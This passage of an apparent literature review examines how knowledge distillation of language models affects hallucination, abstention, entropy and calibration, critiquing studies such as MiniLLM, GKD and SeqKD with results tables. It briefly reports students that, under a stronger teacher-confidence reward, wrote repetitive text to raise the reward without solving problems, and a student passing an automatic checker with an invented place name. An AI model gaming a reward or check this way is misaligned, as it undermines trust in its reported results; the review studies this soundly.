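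The same experiments produced a failure that was neither a wrong answer nor an abstention. The table shows the smallest student's results when it reasoned at length before answering.

| Outcome | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer marked | 24% | 29% |
| Only wrong answers marked | 43% | 13% |
| No answer marked | 33% | 58% |

The student gave far fewer false answers after distillation, but it had not learned to say that it couldn't solve a problem. Every sample without an answer after distillation ran until it reached the length limit. About a quarter of the cut-off samples that the researchers could check contained the correct value somewhere in the working, and 28% of all cut-off samples ended in repetition.

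The teacher's probabilities explain why the student kept writing. The teacher gave stopping a high probability where the student had already stopped, but in a typical response that ran to the length limit, it never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Distillation therefore preserved the student's stops after right answers, removed most of its other stops, and did not teach it to stop anywhere new. When the students answered without a long reasoning phase, they kept finishing their answers, and many wrong answers became right.

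## Hallucination counted in the student's output

Tests of recall and problem-solving count right answers, but they seldom separate confident falsehoods from missing answers. Few studies count unsupported statements directly, and none appears to compare all four objectives on one factual test. Most of the counts come from translation, summarization and reading comprehension, where researchers can check each output against a source text, so they measure faithfulness to that text more than factuality.

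### Training on the teacher's translations

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) compared SeqKD with ordinary training. For each of five language pairs, they trained a large teacher on human translations. They then trained a smaller student and a baseline of the student's size, which differed only in their target text. The student learned from the teacher's greedy translations of the same sentences, and the baseline learned from the human translations.

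The study counts two kinds of hallucination. In an oscillatory hallucination, the model repeats a pair of words at least ten times. One student translated an English sentence about stewards who publish revelations as "Die Heiligen sind in der Regel in der Regel in der Regel" ("The saints are as a rule as a rule as a rule"). In a natural hallucination, the model produces the same translation for at least five different source sentences, which suggests that the translation has little to do with any of them. The count excludes translations with high automatic quality scores, since some source sentences are paraphrases of each other. The table gives both rates as percentages of all translations.

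| Language pair | Oscillatory: teacher | Student | Baseline | Natural: teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.559 |
| German to English | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.614 | 0.583 | 0.487 |
| Polish to English | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 1.203 | 1.192 | 1.107 |
| English to Polish | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 1.737 | 1.737 | 1.610 |
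| French to German | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.799 | 0.784 | 0.666 |

On average, the students produced 31.0% more oscillatory hallucinations than the baselines, but the standard deviation across language pairs was 25.7 points, and there was no increase for Polish to English. The increase in natural hallucinations was smaller, at 13.8%, but it occurred in every pair. Oscillatory hallucinations were also very rare, appearing in only about 7 of every 10,000 translations by even the worst student.

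The two kinds of error probably have different causes. The teacher produced at least as many natural hallucinations as the student in every pair, so the student could have learned them from the teacher's text. Oscillation was rarer in the teacher than in either small model, so copying can't explain it. The teacher's decoding method seems to matter more. When the teacher generated its translations with beam search instead of greedy decoding, oscillation in the students fell below the baseline's rate in both language pairs that Dankers and Raunak tested. Natural hallucinations fell slightly but stayed far above the baseline's rate. Kim and Rush originally used beam search, so the extra oscillation may come from the common shortcut of greedy decoding and not from SeqKD itself.

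In English-to-German translation, even a student with the same layer width as its teacher hallucinated more than the teacher, although it translated better. This result fits poorly with the standard forward-KL argument, in which hallucination arises because the student is too small to represent its teacher.

The students also completed sentences from memory. Dankers and Raunak looked for cases in which a model produced a full training translation when given at most 75% of the source sentence. Such cases made up a 57% larger share of exact reproductions for the students than for the baselines. Given only the words "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student translated them into German and added "AmarillasLatinas.net", the name of a website from the end of the training sentence. The teacher did not add the name when given the same words.

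Despite this, the students were not worse translators on average. From English to German, the student scored 32.5 on BLEU and the baseline 30.2. A benchmark average can therefore improve while rare but severe errors become more common. The students rarely reproduced the translations in which the teacher had been least confident, and their own versions scored higher on an automatic quality metric.

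Adaptive-SeqKD, the remedy in this study, improves the teacher's text without changing the student's objective. Before generating translations, the teacher trains for 200 more steps on 500,000 examples that it already translates confidently and almost word for word. The students then produced 58.9% fewer oscillatory hallucinations, with almost no change in BLEU. When the extra examples were random, oscillation rose by 9.8%, although the results varied widely between pairs. The reduction therefore came from the choice of examples, not the additional training. When the teacher used beam search, the method also cut oscillation by a further 28% and natural hallucinations by 10% for English to German.

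### Soft labels and summaries

To test their argument that soft labels reduce overconfidence, Nguyen and colleagues counted unsupported content in summaries. They fine-tuned three students, with and without the teacher's probabilities, on Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and responses. The students then summarized news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, two collections not used for training. XSum summaries condense the whole article into a single sentence, so they stray from the source more easily.

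The distilled students did not train on soft labels alone. Their loss was

L = L_hard + α L_soft

where α sets the weight of the teacher's probabilities. Two automatic measures then scored the summaries. Factual consistency comes from a model that judges whether the article supports the summary. The factual rate comes from a classifier that looks at how much attention the student pays to the article as it writes, compared with its own earlier words. The table shows the XSum results at the highest α for each student, which was 10 for Llama-2 and 1 for the others.

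| Student | Consistency, hard labels | Consistency, with soft labels | Factual rate, hard labels | Factual rate, with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 76.2 ± 1.5 | 91.2 ± 3.2 | 89.7 ± 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 ± 1.3 | 80.9 ± 0.1 | 59.1 ± 1.4 | 59.6 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0 ± 0.9 | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 71.6 ± 2.2 | 73.6 ± 1.9 |

Consistency rose for all three students and was highest for each at the largest α. That pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, but the gains are small, and many lie within the spread across runs. The runs differ in learning rate and batch size, so the spread doesn't show how much results would vary between repeated runs with the same settings. On CNN/Daily Mail the consistency gains were even smaller (1.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points), and the factual rate fell for both Llama students.

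Llama-2's summaries became more consistent, but their factual rate fell. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the consistency score rewards surface similarity to the article, while the factual rate was designed to detect hallucinations. If so, the largest gain in the study is on the score that is worse at detecting hallucinations.

New training text may also have contributed to that gain, because the researchers added the teacher's greedy answers to the Llama-2 student's training data. The Llama-3.1 and Qwen students trained on the same text in both conditions, so their gains of 1.7 and 1.6 points are better estimates of the effect of soft labels.

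No student in this study trained with reverse KL. Training on hard labels also minimizes forward KL, with the distribution of human text as the target, so the experiment compares two targets under the same divergence. The results give no sign that matching a teacher's probabilities with forward KL makes summaries less faithful than ordinary fine-tuning does, but they don't show whether reverse KL would have done better.

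### MiniLLM's accumulated error

Gu and colleagues recommend reverse KL partly because they expect it to make answers more truthful. But their main evaluations use overlap with reference answers, ratings by GPT-4 and human preferences, none of which counts false statements. Their closest evidence is a measurement of exposure bias in a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. They sampled ten responses to each test prompt and estimated how much extra error the student accumulates from continuing its own text. With the baseline methods, this excess error kept growing as responses got longer. With MiniLLM, their method, it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

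This supports the usual case for on-policy training, but "error" here means how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. MiniLLM trains the student to match the teacher on largely student-written text, so its training objective is close to this measure. The teacher may also assign high probability to sentences that build on a false statement, so a flat error curve doesn't show that the text is true.

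Gu and colleagues split one test set by the length of the reference answer. MiniLLM outperformed the other methods when the reference had six or more tokens, but forward and reverse KL performed similarly when it had five or fewer. They suggest that a short answer leaves few possibilities, so even a small student can cover most of what the teacher might generate. All the methods also scored poorly on short answers because most of the training responses were long. Even so, MiniLLM's gains on long responses are weak grounds for expecting fewer errors on factual questions, which often have short answers such as a name or a date.

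### Adding a reward for faithfulness

Agarwal and colleagues doubted that distillation alone would make summaries more faithful, since large models also write summaries that contradict the article. They therefore combined GKD with reinforcement learning on XSum. A separate classifier judged whether the article entailed each summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the article is, and its score served as a reward r(y). The student, a T5 model with 250 million parameters, trained to maximize

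(1 − α) E_{y∼Q} [r(y)] − α E_{y∼Q} [D(y)]

where D is the divergence from a teacher 12 times as large, in this case JSD(0.9), which is close to reverse KL. At α = 1 the objective is pure distillation, and at α = 0 it is pure reinforcement learning.

As α increased, the summaries overlapped more with the human references, but the gain in factual consistency shrank. With both parts in the objective, the student could write better summaries than before and be more consistent than its teacher. Its summaries also overlapped more with the references than those of a student trained with an earlier method, which uses the same kind of reward but keeps the student close to its own starting point instead of to a teacher.

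In this experiment, the entailment reward made the summaries more faithful, and the teacher mainly helped preserve their quality. This makes sense because the classifier compares the summary with the article, while the divergence compares it only with what the teacher would write. However, the same classifier supplied both the reward and the consistency score, so some of the gain may come from the student learning what the classifier accepts. The experiment used only one divergence, so it does not show whether forward KL would have produced less faithful summaries.

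### Abstaining when the passage has no answer

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, from November 2026, compares forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence on a reading test, with everything else held constant. The students were Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and Llama-3.2-3B, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and they trained on text they generated themselves. The test was the 11,873-question development set of SQuAD 2.0, in which about half of the questions have no answer in the passage.

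The table gives the percentage of correct abstentions and the exact-match score, which covers both kinds of question. Three of the methods also use a model weaker than the student. MAD-OPD has several teachers debate, and W2S-OPD builds an artificial teacher by adding the difference between two models to the student's logits.

| Model or method | Qwen3: correct abstentions | Qwen3: exact match | Llama: correct abstentions | Llama: exact match |
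|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 55.7 | 60.1 | 46.2 | 54.2 |
| Strong teacher | 62.3 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Weak teacher | 30.6 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Forward KL | 69.9 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 65.7 |
| Reverse KL | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 68.3 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 67.4 |
| MAD-OPD | 57.8 | 63.2 | 64.4 | 48.8 |
| W2S-OPD | 59.6 | 66.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Contrastive method | 71.6 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 69.0 |

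The abstention rate subtracted from 100 is roughly how often a student answered a question that the passage could not support. For Qwen3, this was 44% before distillation, 37% after reverse KL and 30% after forward KL. For Llama, it fell from 54% to 31% with reverse KL and 32% with forward KL. Forward KL was clearly better for Qwen3 and about equal to reverse KL for Llama. If forward KL generally made students invent answers, it should have done worse than reverse KL.

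The students did not get these results by refusing everything. About half of the questions are unanswerable, so the two columns together imply a score for the answerable half. For Qwen3, that score rose from about 65% to 73% with forward KL and 72% with reverse KL.

More surprisingly, the Qwen3 student trained with forward KL abstained correctly more often than its teacher. The choice of training questions may explain this. The researchers kept only questions that the weak teacher got wrong in all eight attempts and the strong teacher got right in at least one. The strong teacher was probably more reliable on those questions than on the test as a whole. Selecting them also required an answer key, so the students benefited from information that plain distillation doesn't provide.

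The contrastive method does not minimize a divergence. At each position, it looks for tokens whose probability under the student lies between the two teachers' probabilities, with a gap of more than 0.05 on each side. Suppose a passage doesn't say where a painter was born. The strong teacher gives the token that begins an abstention a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.4 and the weak teacher gives it 0.1. For a city mentioned elsewhere in the passage, the figures are reversed. Training then raises the probability of abstaining and lowers that of the city. Each token's weight is

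tanh [ln (P_strong / P_weak)]

which is 0.96 for the abstention and −0.96 for the city. Tokens that don't fall between the two teachers are ignored. The idea is that a model prone to a particular mistake can help to identify the tokens that lead to it.

W2S-OPD's result for Llama shows how a formatting fault can look like a failure to abstain. The student began its answers with the wrong bracket, so the automatic checker rejected nearly all of them. The strong teacher gave the faulty opening an average probability of 1.25%, but the artificial teacher raised it to 71.1%. Ignoring the fault raises the correct abstention rate from 2.0% to 13.3%, which is still far below the rate before distillation.

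Deciding that a passage lacks an answer is a reading skill. A student could score 100% on this test and still guess whenever it answers from memory, where nothing in the prompt shows which facts it hasn't learned.

The same study also illustrates how invented content can pass an automatic check. One prompt in its instruction-following test asked which French avenue was renamed after Victor Hugo and required the letter v to appear at least 13 times. The contrastive student met all the formal requirements, partly by listing "Ville-Victor", apparently an invented name, among the roads of Paris. The student trained with reverse KL repeated one passage until it exceeded the word limit. The checker failed only the reverse-KL student's response.

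### Overconfidence from reward-trained teachers

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) report that students can inherit overconfidence from teachers trained by reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from "undistillable" teachers, which they created to protect commercial models from copying. These teachers perform well but damage any student that imitates them. The researchers rewarded them for solving the task, staying close to the original teacher, and moving away from the predictions of a small model. One teacher, based on Gemma-3-12B, scored 79% on a test of common-sense questions, but its student's score fell from 69% to 28% after training with GKD.

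To find out how the students failed, Zhan and colleagues read responses to questions that the students had answered correctly before distillation, then used a language model to find similar cases. On questions that required factual knowledge, the students often wrote fluent, false answers with no sign of uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues' explanation is that training with rewards for correct answers encourages a model to guess, and distillation transfers this tendency to the student. In other cases, the students reached the right answer, began to check it unnecessarily and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the right answer 89 to 95% of the time.

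The examples show that distillation can produce confident falsehoods, but the idea that students inherit overconfidence remains a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges. It gives no hallucination rate and does not measure the students' confidence. Its main quantitative sign of overconfidence is a wide gap between how often a student is right at least once in 16 attempts and how often its most common answer is right. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the damaged Gemma student scored 40% by the first measure and 6% by the second, but the gap was almost as wide before distillation (46% and 13%). Answers that vary so much between attempts also suggest that the student's probabilities are spread out, in which case the overconfidence is in the wording of its answers rather than in its token probabilities.

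Results from the study's other teachers also count against the hypothesis. Zhan and colleagues trained "distillable" teachers with the same task reward plus a bonus for staying close to the small model. A Qwen3-1.7B student of one of these teachers improved from 30% to 55% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while GKD with the original teacher reached 46%. Training a teacher on task reward therefore does not by itself ruin the student. These students may still have become more willing to guess, which an accuracy score can't show.

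Their measurements of ordinary teachers are more informative about standard methods. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer each question several times and compared its right answers with its wrong ones. For each answer, they summed the log-ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's over all tokens, which is the sampled estimate of sequence-level reverse KL. A lower total means a smaller distillation loss. The table shows how often a wrong answer had a lower total than a right answer to the same question.

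| Questions | 8-billion teacher | 14-billion teacher | 32-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (easier set) | 36.3% | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Common sense | 36.7% | 33.6% | 31.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.6% | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.6% |

On the hardest knowledge questions, the wrong answer had a lower total loss than the right one more often than not, and larger teachers made this worse. The 8-billion-parameter teacher answers only 32% of these questions correctly, so it often lacks the knowledge to correct the student. Answer length may explain part of the effect, because total loss is biased towards short answers, a bias that MiniLLM reduces with length normalization. With Gemma models, the wrong answer had the lower total less often, in 22 to 39% of cases across the same tests.

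### Teacher feedback on long student-written text

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support for Song and Zheng's caution that a teacher may guide a student poorly after a mistake. A 1.5-billion-parameter student began solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher took over at different points. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. The teacher's highest next-token probability also fell, but it stayed much higher when the teacher continued its own text.

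After many thousands of tokens of the student's text, the teacher's next-token predictions become uncertain, which limits the main advantage of on-policy distillation.

Liu and colleagues argue that the reverse-KL signal then depends only on the student and reinforces the tokens the student already favors. The signal does lose information, but that doesn't mean it reinforces those tokens. If the teacher gives every token nearly the same probability, minimizing reverse KL raises the student's entropy, as the formula in the theory section shows. The student should become less certain at those positions, although it would still not learn which continuation is correct.

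The effect on final accuracy is less clear than the effect on the teacher. On-policy students trained with responses of up to 3,000, 9,000, 16,000 and 39,000 tokens scored 42.9%, 45.8%, 44.2% and 43.3% on the AIME 2024 contest. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so the drop from the best score to the last is less than one problem. On AIME 2026, the score fell from 34.2% at 16,000 tokens to 30.0% at 39,000. Replacing reverse KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence lowered the average score on mathematics and programming tests from 31.6% to 29.1% for the smaller of two students and from 45.8% to 44.3% for the larger one.

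Their remedy rewards the student for choosing tokens that make the teacher more confident about what comes next. It raised the averages by 1.6 and 2.6 points and the AIME 2026 score at 39,000 tokens to 34.9%. But when they made the reward ten times as strong, students wrote repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem. Early versions of MiniLLM failed in a similar way.

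The study covers only mathematics and programming, and it does not count hallucinations. A long biography might show the same decline if early errors made the teacher's predictions less certain. But a teacher can also be very confident after a false statement. If a student wrongly writes that a painter was born in Lyon, the teacher may be nearly certain that the next token is "France", so a reward based on the teacher's confidence would not discourage the mistake.

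### The closest comparisons between objectives

*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) comes close to a full comparison. Singh distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into three smaller ones, using ordinary fine-tuning, logit matching, SeqKD and MiniLLM on the same prompts. Singh then measured how often each student reproduced a training response word for word over a window of 50 tokens.

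| Student's parameters | Fine-tuning | Logit matching | SeqKD | MiniLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| 340 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

MiniLLM's students memorized the least at every size. That is good for privacy, but it is unclear what it means for hallucination, because a memorized response can be true. A student that reproduces few training responses may have learned to generalize, or it may have retained few of their facts. The low figures would fit Tang and Yang's finding that students learn facts poorly with reverse KL, but Singh's experiment doesn't test factual knowledge or include GKD.

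Comparisons on knowledge questions have different limitations. Zhan and colleagues tested fine-tuning, forward KL on fixed text, and GKD with reverse KL, all with ordinary teachers. Their Qwen3 students scored 44.6%, 45.8% and 45.7%, respectively, on MMLU-Pro, and 17.1%, 17.9% and 19.7% on SuperGPQA. These differences are small, and the forward KL and GKD setups differ in both divergence and training text. The researchers also did not test MiniLLM, and their accuracy scores give no credit for abstaining.

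Other studies separate the effect of the divergence from that of the training text but do not measure hallucination. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) varied both on mathematics problems. Reverse KL gave higher average accuracy on either kind of text, but students trained with it were no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Zucchet and Linderman varied the same two choices but measured entropy. For facts recalled from memory, Tang and Yang's experiment with tables of random digits still separates the two effects most clearly, but it includes neither SeqKD nor MiniLLM and gives no credit for abstaining.

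## Entropy and calibration in the student's probabilities

An experimenter studying hallucination can read a student's probabilities at every token, which is faster than checking its statements for truth. If distillation removes the teacher's spread of probability over several competing answers, the student states one of them as if it were the only candidate. And if the probabilities don't match how often the student is right, a program can't use them to decide when the student should abstain. An objective can preserve the teacher's spread but leave the student poorly calibrated, since a student can be exactly as certain as its teacher on average and still be wrong more often.

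### Varying the divergence and the text separately

Reverse KL and on-policy training are usually used together, so either could be the cause when an on-policy student loses variety. To separate the two effects, Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems, with the teachers' long reasoning phase switched off. Each student trained on either its own answers or answers its teacher had written beforehand, with either forward or reverse KL over the full vocabulary. With three teachers, that made twelve runs of 800 steps each. They then measured each student's average entropy per token on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

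With every teacher and both kinds of text, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Training on the student's own text gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The drop in entropy that people associate with on-policy distillation therefore came from reverse KL, and training on the student's own text slightly counteracted it. Teacher size had little effect on entropy. The three teachers have almost the same entropy on their own answers, and Qwen's developers had distilled all of them from the same larger models.

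Entropy on the student's own answers can change because the student becomes more or less certain or because it writes different answers. Zucchet and Linderman therefore also measured entropy on a fixed set of teacher answers, so that any change had to come from the student's weights. Forward KL again raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, most of all when the student had trained on the teacher's text.

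Each run used a single random seed. The averages pool all tokens, so long answers count for more, and averaging by answer instead can move the result in the opposite direction. Zucchet and Linderman also discarded about a third of the teachers' answers because they reached no final result within 4,096 tokens, so the teacher's text over-represents problems with short solutions. The low-precision arithmetic froze a parameter that controls the overall scale of the logits. The entropy identity depends on that scale, so these runs don't test it.

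Higher entropy reduced accuracy, but much of the loss may have come from the sampling method. In checks during training, with sampling at temperature 1, reverse KL slightly improved on the starting student and forward KL did worse, particularly on the student's own text. A student with a broad distribution is more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution. At temperature 0.6, with the least likely tokens cut off, all twelve students scored between 43.00% and 46.27%, above the starting score of 42.87%.

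*Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, whose set-up Zucchet and Linderman followed, also found that the direction of the KL affected entropy far more than the source of the text did. It then trained the distilled students further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and long training texts, the student distilled with reverse KL on its own text fell from about 45% to about 36% on MATH500 during this stage, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to about 45%. The paper attributes this to low entropy limiting exploration, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the student sometimes produces. The same limit would apply to Schulman's proposal to teach hedging by reinforcement learning, because a student that never samples "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. These experiments rewarded only correct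 mathematics, so they don't test whether low entropy prevents a student from learning to hedge.

### When the teacher is a copy of the student

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra material in its prompt, so a drop in the student's entropy can lower the teacher's entropy and lead to further drops. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions, with feedback on the task in the teacher's prompt. The feedback makes the teacher's predictions more certain. Under reverse KL, the student's predictions became more certain still, the next version of the teacher started with that higher certainty, and entropy collapsed.

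With the equally weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, entropy did not collapse when the teacher's weights were a slowly moving average of the student's, but it did when the teacher was always the current student. On grade-school arithmetic, with a smaller model and three seeds, reverse KL left the student below its starting accuracy at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Students trained with divergences closer to forward KL still improved at learning rates up to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

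Shenfeld and colleagues describe their self-distillation method as reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman say the code uses forward KL. If so, the method's success in teaching new knowledge is not evidence that on-policy reverse KL can do the same. That success fits better with Tang and Yang's finding that forward KL on the student's own text teaches facts well.

### Entropy compared with cross-entropy

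An entropy of 0.6 nats may be too high or too low, depending on how well the student predicts the next token. Comparing it with cross-entropy is one way to tell. The student's surprisal for a token v is −ln Q(v). Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next, and entropy is what that average would be if the tokens followed the student's own probabilities. If cross-entropy is higher than entropy, the student is overconfident on average.

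In the earlier example of 70 painters from Paris and 30 from Lyon, the forward-KL student gives Paris a probability of 0.696. Its entropy and its cross-entropy on the teacher's answers are both 0.61 nats. The reverse-KL student gives Paris 0.86. Its entropy is 0.40 nats but its cross-entropy is 0.71, because the teacher answers Lyon far more often than the student's probabilities imply.

Zucchet and Linderman made this comparison for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Ordinary training on text minimizes forward KL, so the entropy identity predicts that the two figures will agree on the training data, and they agreed closely. Where pretrained models fit their data badly, they tend to give probability to words that wouldn't occur rather than too much to the words they rate most likely. The agreement holds on average, so it doesn't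 rule out overconfidence on rare facts.

Fine-tuning lowered the OLMo 2 models' entropy on every kind of text, because fine-tuning data is more predictable than web text. On the pretraining data, their entropy no longer matched their cross-entropy. SeqKD is fine-tuning of this kind, so a student may end up with a level of certainty that suits its teacher's answers but not other text.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared forward and reverse KL in pretraining. With a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher, a 546-million-parameter student reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 under forward KL and 2.70 under reverse KL. The gap of 0.28 nats means the reverse-KL student typically gave the next token about three quarters of the probability that the forward-KL student gave it. The paper recommends forward KL, which also needs slightly less computation because it doesn't require the student's entropy.

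Comparing the students by cross-entropy favours forward KL. Minimizing forward KL is the same as minimizing cross-entropy against the teacher, so the forward-KL student was trained on something very close to the test. Reverse KL also penalizes a student only slightly for dropping tokens, but cross-entropy penalizes it heavily whenever a dropped token appears. Cross-entropy is still somewhat informative about calibration, because for a given amount of knowledge it is lowest when the probabilities are accurate. But the reverse-KL student's cross-entropy could be higher because it was overconfident or because it had learned less, and this measure alone can't distinguish the two.

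### Variety at different sampling temperatures

A developer can make a student's outputs more or less varied after training by changing the sampling temperature. Agarwal and colleagues examined how temperature interacts with the choice of divergence. They distilled a 77-million-parameter T5 student on XSum summarization, training it only on text it had generated, and sampled from it at several temperatures. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is 100 if the outputs are all the same and 0 at maximum diversity.

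The students' outputs became steadily less varied as the divergence moved from forward KL through the Jensen–Shannon family to reverse KL. Divergences near reverse KL gave better quality at temperature 1, but lowering the temperature shrank this advantage and reduced variety for every student. A developer can therefore get much of reverse KL's benefit by training with forward KL and sampling at a lower temperature, which agrees with the accuracy results in Zucchet and Linderman's experiment.

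Sampling the forward-KL student at a temperature of 0.45 raises its probability for Paris from 0.696 to 0.86, the same as the reverse-KL student's at temperature 1. But a program that decides when to abstain can still read the forward-KL student's original 0.696 and withhold the answer. In the reverse-KL student, the sharpening is part of the weights, and its strength depends on how certain the teacher was.

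Neither route distinguishes uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. A low temperature suppresses both unusual wordings and competing factual answers, so a student that gives two birthplaces similar probabilities will name the same one nearly every time.

Gu and colleagues report that MiniLLM loses almost no diversity. On their main test set, 99.0% of the four-word sequences in its responses were distinct, compared with 99.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. This measure mainly detects repetition. They did not measure whether a student gives different answers to the same prompt, reasoning that one correct answer is enough for many uses. For a factual question, though, disagreement between a student's own samples is one of the few signs that it is guessing.

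### MiniLLM's calibration table

The most direct evidence for reverse KL comes from the same paper. Gu and colleagues measured the calibration of 7-billion-parameter LLaMA students on two classification tasks, SST2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). They gave each model an instruction without examples and used the probability of the label word as its confidence. The error rates in the table are 1 minus the accuracies they report.

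| | SST2: ECE | SST2: error rate | BoolQ: ECE | BoolQ: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.356 | 0.255 |
| Logit matching | 0.191 | 0.153 | 0.682 | 0.365 |
| SeqKD | 0.243 | 0.335 | 0.681 | 0.372 |
| MiniLLM | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.502 | 0.322 |

MiniLLM, which uses reverse KL, has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three students on both tasks. Gu and colleagues suspect that the other two students are less well calibrated because of the same weakness of forward KL that they think causes hallucination. MiniLLM's low ECE seems to contradict the evidence that reverse KL makes students too certain.

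The contradiction is weaker than it looks because ECE depends on accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE of such a model can't exceed its error rate. SeqKD got a third of the SST2 answers wrong and MiniLLM a tenth, so overconfidence could raise SeqKD's ECE much higher.

The table is consistent with both students being overconfident throughout on SST2, but it cannot confirm this because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If they were, each student's average confidence would equal its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 0.897 + 0.099 = 0.996 for MiniLLM and 0.665 + 0.243 = 0.908 for SeqKD. MiniLLM would then have the better ECE despite assigning a probability close to 1 to almost every answer, including the wrong ones, while SeqKD would be less confident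 on average.

Overconfidence alone can't explain the BoolQ figures, because every ECE in that column, including the teacher's, is higher than the corresponding error rate. Underconfidence alone can't explain the logit-matching and SeqKD figures either, because a consistently underconfident model's ECE can't exceed its accuracy, and these students' ECEs exceed their accuracies of 63.5% and 62.8%. Both students must have been too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others. The measurement may be one reason, because a model that spreads its probability over words other than "yes" and "no" gives the label word a low probability even when it clearly prefers one label to the other.

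The table shows that the full MiniLLM recipe kept the student closer to the teacher on the short classification tasks SST2 and BoolQ. Even a perfect measure of calibration couldn't establish that reverse KL was the cause, because MiniLLM and the baselines differ in their training text as well as their divergence. MiniLLM's extra training on general text may also have contributed, since it is meant to preserve performance on standard benchmarks like these. The table also doesn't cover facts recalled from memory.

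### How much uncertainty survives in the teacher's text

SeqKD doesn't give the student the teacher's probabilities, so the student can learn about the teacher's uncertainty only from how much the teacher's answers vary. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) distinguishes the spread of answers within one student from the differences between students trained the same way. Ideally, a student's spread would match its teacher's, and there would be no differences between students.

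Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions, using one sampled teacher answer per question. They converted each model's answers into vectors that represent meaning and computed how much these varied. In their first experiment, the students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's, as one would expect if each student learned a single answer from a varied distribution. In a second experiment, with twenty students trained on identical teacher answers, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, a difference Cui and Pei call negligible.

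The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. Training on one sampled answer per question narrows the student's distribution if the student memorizes that answer. A student that learns what similar questions have in common can instead recover some of the teacher's spread from the varied samples across many questions. Similarly, Cui and Pei's small handwritten-digit classifiers trained only on the teacher's top label, yet their entropy was close to the teacher's.

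When Cui and Pei added a little noise to DistilGPT2's starting weights and kept the teacher's answers fixed, the resulting students agreed less with the teacher and with each other. Two students of the same teacher may therefore guess differently on the same question, and testing only one student would not reveal this.

Their remedies use several teacher answers per question. The simplest trains on all of them. A refinement, variance-weighting, also draws on the student's own estimate and trusts whichever model varies less. For numerical outputs, the teacher's weight is

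w_T = (1/σ_T²) / (1/σ_T² + 1/σ_S²)

where σ_T² and σ_S² are the variances of the teacher's and the student's outputs. If the teacher's outputs vary four times as much as the student's, the teacher gets a weight of 0.2.

| Training of the student | Similarity to reference answers | Match with the teacher's variability (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher answer | 0.319 | 0.071 |
| Five teacher answers | 0.353 | 0.138 |
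| Five answers, variance-weighted | 0.365 | 0.152 |

Distilling from more answers improved both measures. But a student fine-tuned directly, without distillation, reached an R² of 0.151, so the best method only recovered what distilling from a single answer had lost. Cui and Pei describe the gains as a reduction in hallucination, but their evidence is the similarity score, which can still be high when an answer names the wrong drug or gene in an otherwise correct sentence.

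Variance-weighting could also backfire when the student lacks a fact. A student that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time has low variance, so the formula would give less weight to an uncertain teacher.

### Does reverse KL hide gaps in knowledge?

Entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. Statisticians separate what a model doesn't know, which they call epistemic uncertainty, from variation that would remain even with full knowledge. One way to measure it is to compare several models that are all plausible given the same data:

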